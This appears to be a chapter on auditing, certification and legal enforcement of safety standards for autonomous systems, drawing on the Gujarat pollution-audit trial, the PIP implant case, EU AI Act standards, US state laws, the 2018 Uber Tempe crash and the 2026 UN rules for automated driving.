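The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

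To check the auditors' honesty in both groups, the researchers sent engineers to take the same readings. Among plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

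Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

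About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator using its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

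Because the researchers introduced the changes together, we cannot tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. The changes probably also depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants would have about an 89% chance of facing at least one.

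Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and pollution audits differ from ISO/IEC 42001 audits in important ways. A second engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a hospital's risk assessment is adequate. Certifiers of management systems also depend more on their reputation with customers than does an auditor whose report only a regulator reads. However, vaguer criteria make leniency harder to detect. Accreditation bodies watch some audits, but the auditors know they are being watched, so this is a weaker check than an unannounced repeat audit.

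A certification scheme for autonomous systems could adopt all of these measures. Hospitals would pay into a fund, the scheme would assign auditors at random, and a second team would repeat a random sample of their work. This would cost more, and random assignment would be difficult where only a few auditors understand the technology. Longer assignments would help, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for other complex audits, because auditors would not have to learn a new client's systems every year.

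Governments have adopted only some of these ideas. Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the national rules introduced random assignment and banned auditors from working for projects where they have financial or family links. But Mongabay-India notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

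### The PIP breast implants

In Gujarat, many auditors knew or should have known that their reports were false. An honest auditor can also fail if the client deceives her and she has no duty to look where the deception would be visible. This is roughly how TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, described its role in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants.

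From 1997, TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system under the EU's medical-device rules. It also examined the design documents for the implants, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested during those years. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court later sent Mas to prison for fraud.

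TÜV Rheinland reviewed documents that described a safe product, but PIP was selling a different one. The auditors could have discovered the fraud by comparing purchases with sales, which would have shown that PIP bought much less approved gel than it needed to fill its implants. A laboratory test of a few implants taken from stock could also have identified the wrong gel.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical-device rules required of a certifier. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the court held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary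 steps to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, and left the conditions for compensation to national law.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had found no sign that TÜV Rheinland had received any such warning. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the Aix decision in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women. A certifier's legal duties can therefore depend heavily on what a court thinks the certifier should have noticed, and a patient may wait more than a decade for the courts to decide a claim.

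The PIP case supports different safeguards from the Gujarat trial, because paying auditors from a central fund would not have revealed silicone that PIP had hidden before an announced visit. Unannounced inspections, tests of products from stock and comparisons of purchases with output might have revealed it. The EU's current medical-device regulation, adopted in 2017, requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of devices. Possible liability to patients gives certifiers another reason to follow up warning signs, but it may make certification more expensive.

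A dishonest robot manufacturer could deceive auditors more easily than PIP did, because it can replace software in minutes. It could show them a cautious version of the navigation model and send hospitals a faster one. To detect this, auditors could visit a hospital without warning, compare the software on its robots with the version in the manufacturer's test records, and test how the robots respond to a dummy in the corridor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows unannounced audits in some circumstances but does not make them routine. A certifier that audits only the manufacturer's management system has no duty to test a robot.

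## How a voluntary standard becomes enforceable

A robot manufacturer that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can keep selling robots, because neither ISO nor a certification body can stop it. A standard becomes enforceable when a customer, an injured patient, a regulator or someone else with legal rights or powers can rely on it.

| Route | Who uses it | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or public tender | The customer | The sale, payment, damages or the end of the contract |
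| Negligence or product liability | The injured person | Compensation |
| False claim of compliance | Consumer-protection authorities, customers and, for US federal contracts, the Justice Department | Orders, penalties or damages |
| Citation in EU law | Providers rely on the standard; market surveillance authorities enforce the law behind it | Fines, withdrawal or recall |
| Statutory defence | A company that an authority sues | The penalty it would otherwise pay |

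### Contracts, injuries and false claims

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard enforceable is to put it in a contract. If the hospital's purchase contract requires the robots to stop within 0.7 metres and the manufacturer to keep its certificate, the hospital can sue over a breach of either term. But a lapsed certificate causes no obvious financial loss, so the hospital might win its case and receive very little. It would be better protected if the contract specified a remedy, such as a right to withhold payment or return the robots. Patients usually cannot enforce the contract, because they are not parties to it.

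Public hospitals in the EU have less freedom, since they normally buy expensive equipment by tender. Directive 2014/24 on public procurement lets them refer to a standard in their specifications, but they must add "or equivalent" and accept proof that another solution meets the same need. Even so, a tender can put more pressure on a small manufacturer than the risk of a fine, because a bidder without acceptable evidence loses the sale immediately.

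A patient whose hip the robot breaks can sue for negligence, but she has to show that the manufacturer or the hospital failed to take reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence of what reasonable care involves. If the standard calls for an independent backup stop and the manufacturer left it out, the manufacturer will need a good explanation. Following the standard helps the manufacturer but does not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

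In the EU, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Directive 2024/2853 covers products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger this presumption, but it may help her show that the product broke the law that the standard supports.

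Authorities can also act against a company that claims to meet a standard when it does not. In 2014 the privacy certifier TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it promised. A supplier that knowingly makes false claims to the US government risks paying three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A manufacturer can avoid this kind of enforcement by making no claims about standards.

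### From the Commission's request to citation

Standards have a more formal role in EU product law. Since 1985, EU product legislation has set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

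The request states which legal requirements the standard should cover. For AI, the Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to a Council of the EU timeline, a second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, then draft the text. Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors", who look for problems but do not write the standard, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. Once CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission assesses whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation.

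Citation creates the presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. An authority can do so, for example, by showing that the company did not follow the standard.

EN 18286 is the standard on quality management for providers of AI systems. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A manufacturer that adopted the standard in August therefore had a good guide to the law but no presumption of conformity until October.

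*Article 41* of the Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. These specifications give the same presumption, and a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission may adopt them only if it doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period, and it must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements. The risk-management standard, EN 18228, has missed the August 2026 deadline, but it is due for publication in March 2027, so the Commission could reasonably decide to wait.

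### What the citation of EN 18286 covers

Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system that includes the provider's data management procedures and its risk management system under Article 9. EN 18286 can help show that the provider has both. It does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, that the training data are good enough or that a person can oversee the system properly. Those requirements come from Articles 9, 10 and 14, which other standards will cover. CEN-CENELEC therefore describes EN 18286 as one part of a broader suite of standards.

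A cited standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. A provider should read it closely because the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the amended text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*.

Read literally, Article 40(1) does not extend the presumption of conformity to Article 17, which contains the duty that EN 18286 was written to support. For high-risk systems, the presumption applies to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15, but Article 17 is in Section 3.

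An amendment of July 2026, in the text on EUR-Lex, supports the opposite reading. It requires the Commission to request further standards that make it easier to comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, and it refers to a presumption of conformity with both Section 2 and Section 3. The legislators evidently thought a standard could give a presumption for Section 3, but they left the wording of Article 40(1) unchanged. The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 also makes little sense unless the standard has some legal effect. A cautious provider would still keep its own explanation of how it meets each part of Article 17, in case an authority or a court prefers the literal reading.

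ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity, even to a certified provider. A provider may use its ISO/IEC 42001 records as evidence, but it must show how they satisfy Article 17. The presumption from EN 18286 depends on following the standard, so a provider can rely on it without hiring a certification body. A provider that stops following the standard loses the presumption, even if it still holds a certificate.

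### Who checks a system before it goes on sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, the provider does this assessment itself, and no outside body has to approve the result. Under the procedure in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its design process and post-market monitoring match that documentation.

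Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the main exception in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied the harmonised standards may assess itself or use a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state to assess products. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it can rely on common specifications. As more standards are cited in the EU's Official Journal, more biometric providers will therefore be able to assess themselves. Because the standard in effect replaces an independent check, it is more important that its requirements are specific enough for an authority to verify later.

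The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer with a high-risk AI system may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Section 2. The set of standards needed is still incomplete.

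Most of the AI Act will not apply directly to the hospital's delivery robot, because Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery to the group of products that the Act governs mostly through other laws. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add to the EU's Machinery Regulation requirements for high-risk AI that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk, quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. Until there are cited standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that complies with the relevant standards cited under the AI Act also gets a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. EN 18286 could therefore still help the robot's manufacturer. A robot that legally counted as a medical device would remain directly under the AI Act.

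This matters only if the robot's AI is high-risk. AI built into a product is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A model that predicts when to order batteries would be excluded. The navigation model would probably count as a safety component, even if the manufacturer bought it to speed up deliveries, because a mistake could send the robot into a patient.

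### Dates, inspections and fines

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its recitals state that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation did not postpone Article 40, so EN 18286 was able to gain its legal status more than a year before providers have to comply with Article 17.

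Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to sell existing designs to other customers early. It could also discourage later safety improvements large enough to count as significant changes.

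After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation, have the system tested and, under certain conditions, inspect its source code. If the system does not comply with the rules, they can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the provider assessed the system itself, the authorities may be the first people outside the company to examine the evidence.

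The Commission's AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervises some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order.

Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers who break their duties. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger companies called "small mid-caps". A robot manufacturer with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000.

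As an illustration, if that manufacturer thought it had a 1% chance a year of receiving the maximum fine, the expected cost would be €6,000 a year, less than the price of a decent audit. It might worry more about having to recall every robot it had sold. Both threats depend on how often authorities inspect, and the Act sets no minimum number of inspections.

A provider cannot be fined or made to recall a system merely for departing from EN 18286, because it is free to satisfy Article 17 in another way. Even a provider that follows the standard perfectly can be fined if its system breaks Article 9.

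### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Some US states have used standards mainly to protect companies that follow them. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

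A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk-management framework for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, although the statute does not name it. Following a framework is not enough if the company does not discover the violation. A company that discovers it through testing or a complaint has a defence without following any framework.

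The Texas defence is therefore a weaker incentive to adopt a standard than it first appears. NIST's profile contains no requirements, so it is also unclear what would count as substantial compliance with it. The defence applies only to the attorney general's case under this law, so it would not protect the robot's manufacturer from a patient who sued for negligence over a broken hip.

Colorado's 2024 AI law gave standards a larger role. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Most companies that used such AI also had to run a risk-management programme. A company that discovered and corrected a violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

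The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, that applies from January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and letting people have a human review them. It drops the compulsory risk-management programme and the defence that went with it. A company that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly to qualify for Colorado's defence would not have received that legal protection.

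### Whether safe harbours reward safety or paperwork

A rule that protects companies from liability if they follow a recognised standard is often called a safe harbour. Supporters argue that it encourages companies to adopt good practice before regulators have the staff to inspect them. It also gives a small company a clear target, whereas a duty of "reasonable care" might leave it unsure what to do. Ohio adopted a strong version for cybersecurity in 2018. If a company's security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 family, the company has a defence when people sue it under state law claiming that inadequate security caused a data breach.

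Suppose a legislature extended Ohio's approach to injuries from robots, so that any manufacturer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate no longer had to compensate patients. Using the earlier illustrative figures, a manufacturer with 100 robots that just meet the risk limit would expect 0.025 serious injuries a year. At €40,000 per injury, the safe harbour would save it €1,000 a year. A manufacturer whose 100 robots had no backup stop would expect five serious injuries and save €200,000 a year.

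If certification cost €30,000 a year, the more dangerous manufacturer would have a strong financial reason to seek the protection and the safer one would have none. The safe harbour would also remove a €200,000-a-year incentive to fit a backup stop. This would matter less if dangerous manufacturers could not get the certificate, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a backup stop or set a limit on injuries.

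Supporters could reply that conforming would make the dangerous robots safer. The manufacturer would have to assess its risks, and a manager would have to sign a document accepting five serious injuries a year. Many managers would refuse, and some companies would fit the backup stop as a result. But the company would get its protection whether or not the manager refused. Without lawsuits, outsiders would also be less likely to see the document.

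The objection about paperwork is therefore strong against a safe harbour that blocks compensation and depends only on a management system. It is much weaker if the safe harbour covers only public penalties, requires the product to pass a test that others can repeat, and ends if the company ignores a known fault. For example, a legislature could reduce the fine for a manufacturer whose robot stopped before hitting a dummy in an unannounced test.

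The EU's presumption of conformity has some of these limits. Authorities can rebut it, it applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and it does not cancel a patient's right to compensation. How much assurance it offers about a particular system will depend on how specific the later standards on risk, accuracy and human oversight are.

### Standards as part of EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the legal status of harmonised standards in a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction had bought the stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swelled and damaged the floors and ceilings. It was supposed to meet an Irish standard that implemented a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how the European standard affected the case.

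In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The court can therefore interpret the standard, even though a private body wrote it and nobody has to follow it. The court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, from requesting the standard to publishing its reference. This makes the quality of the Commission's supervision legally important and strengthens the European Ombudsman's November 2026 call for more transparency in the drafting of AI standards.

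The court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not determine whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law, which was for the Irish courts to decide. By the same reasoning, a robot manufacturer that benefits from a presumption of conformity could still lose a contract claim if its robots were unfit for hospital corridors.

If a standard is part of the law, people have a good argument that they should be able to read it for free. But CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards and rely partly on the income. In 2018 the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, mainly to protect their copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

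The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It held that disclosure served an overriding public interest, because people need to find out what the law requires of them and whether others are complying. The court decided only that the Commission should have granted access to the requested documents. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to put them online for free.

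The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it. A nurses' union that wanted to check the manufacturer's claims could ask the Commission for the text under the EU's rules on access to documents. The union would have a much weaker case for access to ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not cited, and would probably have to buy a copy.

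## Driverless vehicles: the layers combined in regulation

New United Nations rules for driverless vehicles combine organisational, risk-management and engineering requirements in a single legal text. A rule that covered only one of these areas would have missed much of what went wrong in a fatal crash in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with one employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving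 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers.

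At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so in emergencies the car delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the force of an impact. The car slowed gradually and hit her at 39 mph. Uber later removed the delay and allowed the brakes to act faster. By a rough calculation, hard braking with those settings, starting at the 1.2-second mark, would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

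The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched it off during self-driving tests because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also treated her inattention as something Uber should have expected. People are bad at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two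 people to one.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had a list of core values, which the NTSB described as "statements of intent". It also banned phone use, and in the year before the crash it caught 18 operators violating the ban, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Under a management-system standard, 18 similar violations would have called for corrective action on whatever made them common, such as long, uneventful shifts alone in the car.

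The NTSB told Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It asked Arizona to require anyone testing self-driving cars to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate each application. It asked the federal vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to make safety self-assessment reports compulsory and to evaluate them. NHTSA's guidance listed 12 safety areas but gave little detail on how to achieve them, and reporting was voluntary. Only 16 companies had submitted a report, while 62 had permits to test in California.

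### Three standards for different kinds of danger

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. That matters because ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. It adapts IEC 61508 to cars and has its own grades, similar to SILs. Engineers assign the grades according to how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to intervene, so more of its functions need a high grade. ISO 26262 would help if the radar lost power or a computer froze, but it helps much less when software works as designed and still loses track of a woman with a bicycle.

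ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of that second kind and foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun, an unusual vehicle or a pedestrian whose outline merges with a bicycle. They then redesign the system, restrict where it may operate or add a safeguard. They also have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, mainly through varied testing. Uber could have found the hazard in Tempe without such a search, because its operators met jaywalkers routinely, but it needed a process to turn that knowledge into a software requirement.

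UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers how a company combines such work into a safety case for an autonomous product. It has long lists of topics the safety case must address, and it requires the company to have the case independently assessed. The company must also measure after launch whether the assumptions in the case still hold. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular sensor. Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 existed when Uber was testing in Tempe.

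ISO has since added broader guidance, ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving from design to use on the road. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, the guidance exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out.

All this work depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions that an automated driving system is designed for, including roads, speeds, weather and light. Uber's covered mapped routes in Tempe at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software prevented operators from engaging the system off the mapped routes, but operators had to enforce the weather limits themselves.

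If the system fails or leaves its domain, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop. As with the hospital robot, which state is safe depends on the situation. Uber's car responded to some sudden faults only by sounding an alert and handing control to the operator, so its fallback depended on a person whose attention was unreliable.

### From a claim to its evidence

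A vehicle's safety case has to describe the vehicle and its operation, and include evidence from safety analysis, testing and the company's safety management, with an argument that the evidence is sufficient. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposes two safety cases for automated vehicles, one from the manufacturer and one from the operator. In the hospital example, the manufacturer would argue that its robot stops for patients under stated conditions, and the hospital, as the operator, would argue that its corridors, ramps and staffing meet those conditions.

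One branch of a safety case for a driverless taxi might begin with the claim that, on lit city streets at up to 45 mph, the taxi responds to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would. The manufacturer would divide this claim into smaller ones that it can support separately. The example and the speed are illustrative.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
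|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person at least 39 metres ahead | Track tests at night with dummies on foot, in wheelchairs and pushing bicycles |
| The software keeps predicting her path when its classification of her changes | Simulated crossings in which engineers force the classification to change, with a sample repeated on a track |
| The taxi brakes hard even if it can only reduce the force of the impact | Brake tests from several speeds and distances |
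| A separate emergency brake acts if the main software fails | Tests with deliberate faults, and proof that the two systems do not share sensors or power |

The 39 metres is the distance a taxi needs to stop from 45 mph. It travels 10 metres in the half-second it needs to respond and 29 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 61 metres. The manufacturer must then prove a longer detection range, lower the speed or exclude wet roads from the operational design domain.

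Uber's car would have passed the first test, because it detected the woman at 107 metres. It would have failed the second and third, and Uber had disabled the most obvious candidate for the fourth. Writing out the branch would have exposed these weaknesses before the car went on the road, but somebody at Uber would have needed the authority to fix them.

An assessor should also notice that nothing in the table concerns human drivers, so the comparison in the main claim is unsupported even if all four smaller claims are true. The manufacturer would have to add evidence of how quickly careful drivers notice and brake for people in the same conditions.

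The amount of evidence matters too. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 varied crossings without a failure. At that rate, a fleet that met 2,000 such crossings a month would have about two failures a month. An independent emergency brake that missed no more than 1 in 100 of those failures would reduce the rate to about one every four years.

### What the UN rules require

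On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems. The two share most of their technical content and apply to cars that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, including those that can prompt a person to take over. They do not cover driver-assistance systems, which need constant supervision.

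A manufacturer must run a safety management system covering development, production and use on the road. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January 2026 draft GTR, reports that the draft requires periodic independent audits, both internal and external. If such a rule had applied in Arizona, Uber could not have relied on a list of values and a head of operations with no safety background to manage safety.

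The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft's requirements for driving are qualitative. The system must not cause a collision, must respond to relevant objects and events, and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The last requirement would have ruled out Uber's decision not to brake hard when a crash was inevitable.

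Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. *ADS* (2026), on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises an amendment proposed in June 2026 that would require the manufacturer to document the purpose and limits of each simulation tool. The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the drafting papers, these tests may take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. One proposal for the accompanying guidance notes that the laboratories involved need no accreditation. Another would require a manufacturer whose car crashes during testing to find the root cause and, if the car contributed, to show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

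After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car must carry a recorder that stores safety-related data. These requirements resemble post-market monitoring under EN 18286. They could reveal a problem before anyone dies if manufacturers examine near-misses and sudden braking as well as crashes.

The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" where American documents use "minimal risk condition". Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car in that condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but how it gets there depends on the situation and the car's abilities.

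The working group listed remote assistance, in which control-room staff help a stuck car, among the subjects that the first texts leave for later versions. A driverless taxi service may depend heavily on these staff, whose attention can lapse as the operator's did in Tempe. The group also listed in-service monitoring and the safety-case requirements as provisions to improve.

### Approval, self-certification and dates

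The two texts have different legal effects because they belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. In most of these places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and members that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. GTR No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

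Regulation No. 185, voted on in June, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members object. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. The regulation will not apply to members that object or give notice that they do not yet intend to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had estimated that the regulation would take effect about a month after the vote.

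The vote itself establishes a GTR, so it needs no such waiting period. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is then expected to start its national process, and must explain in writing if it concludes it cannot adopt the text.

| Place | How a vehicle reaches the market | Likely effect of the UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority approves the type before sale | Regulation No. 185 joins existing EU rules on fully automated vehicles |
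| Japan and South Korea | An authority checks the vehicle under the national system | Both are likely to apply Regulation No. 185 |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | None unless NHTSA or Congress acts |
| China | National rules apply | A national regulation based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions |
| Australia | It belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals | The GTR may shape national rules |

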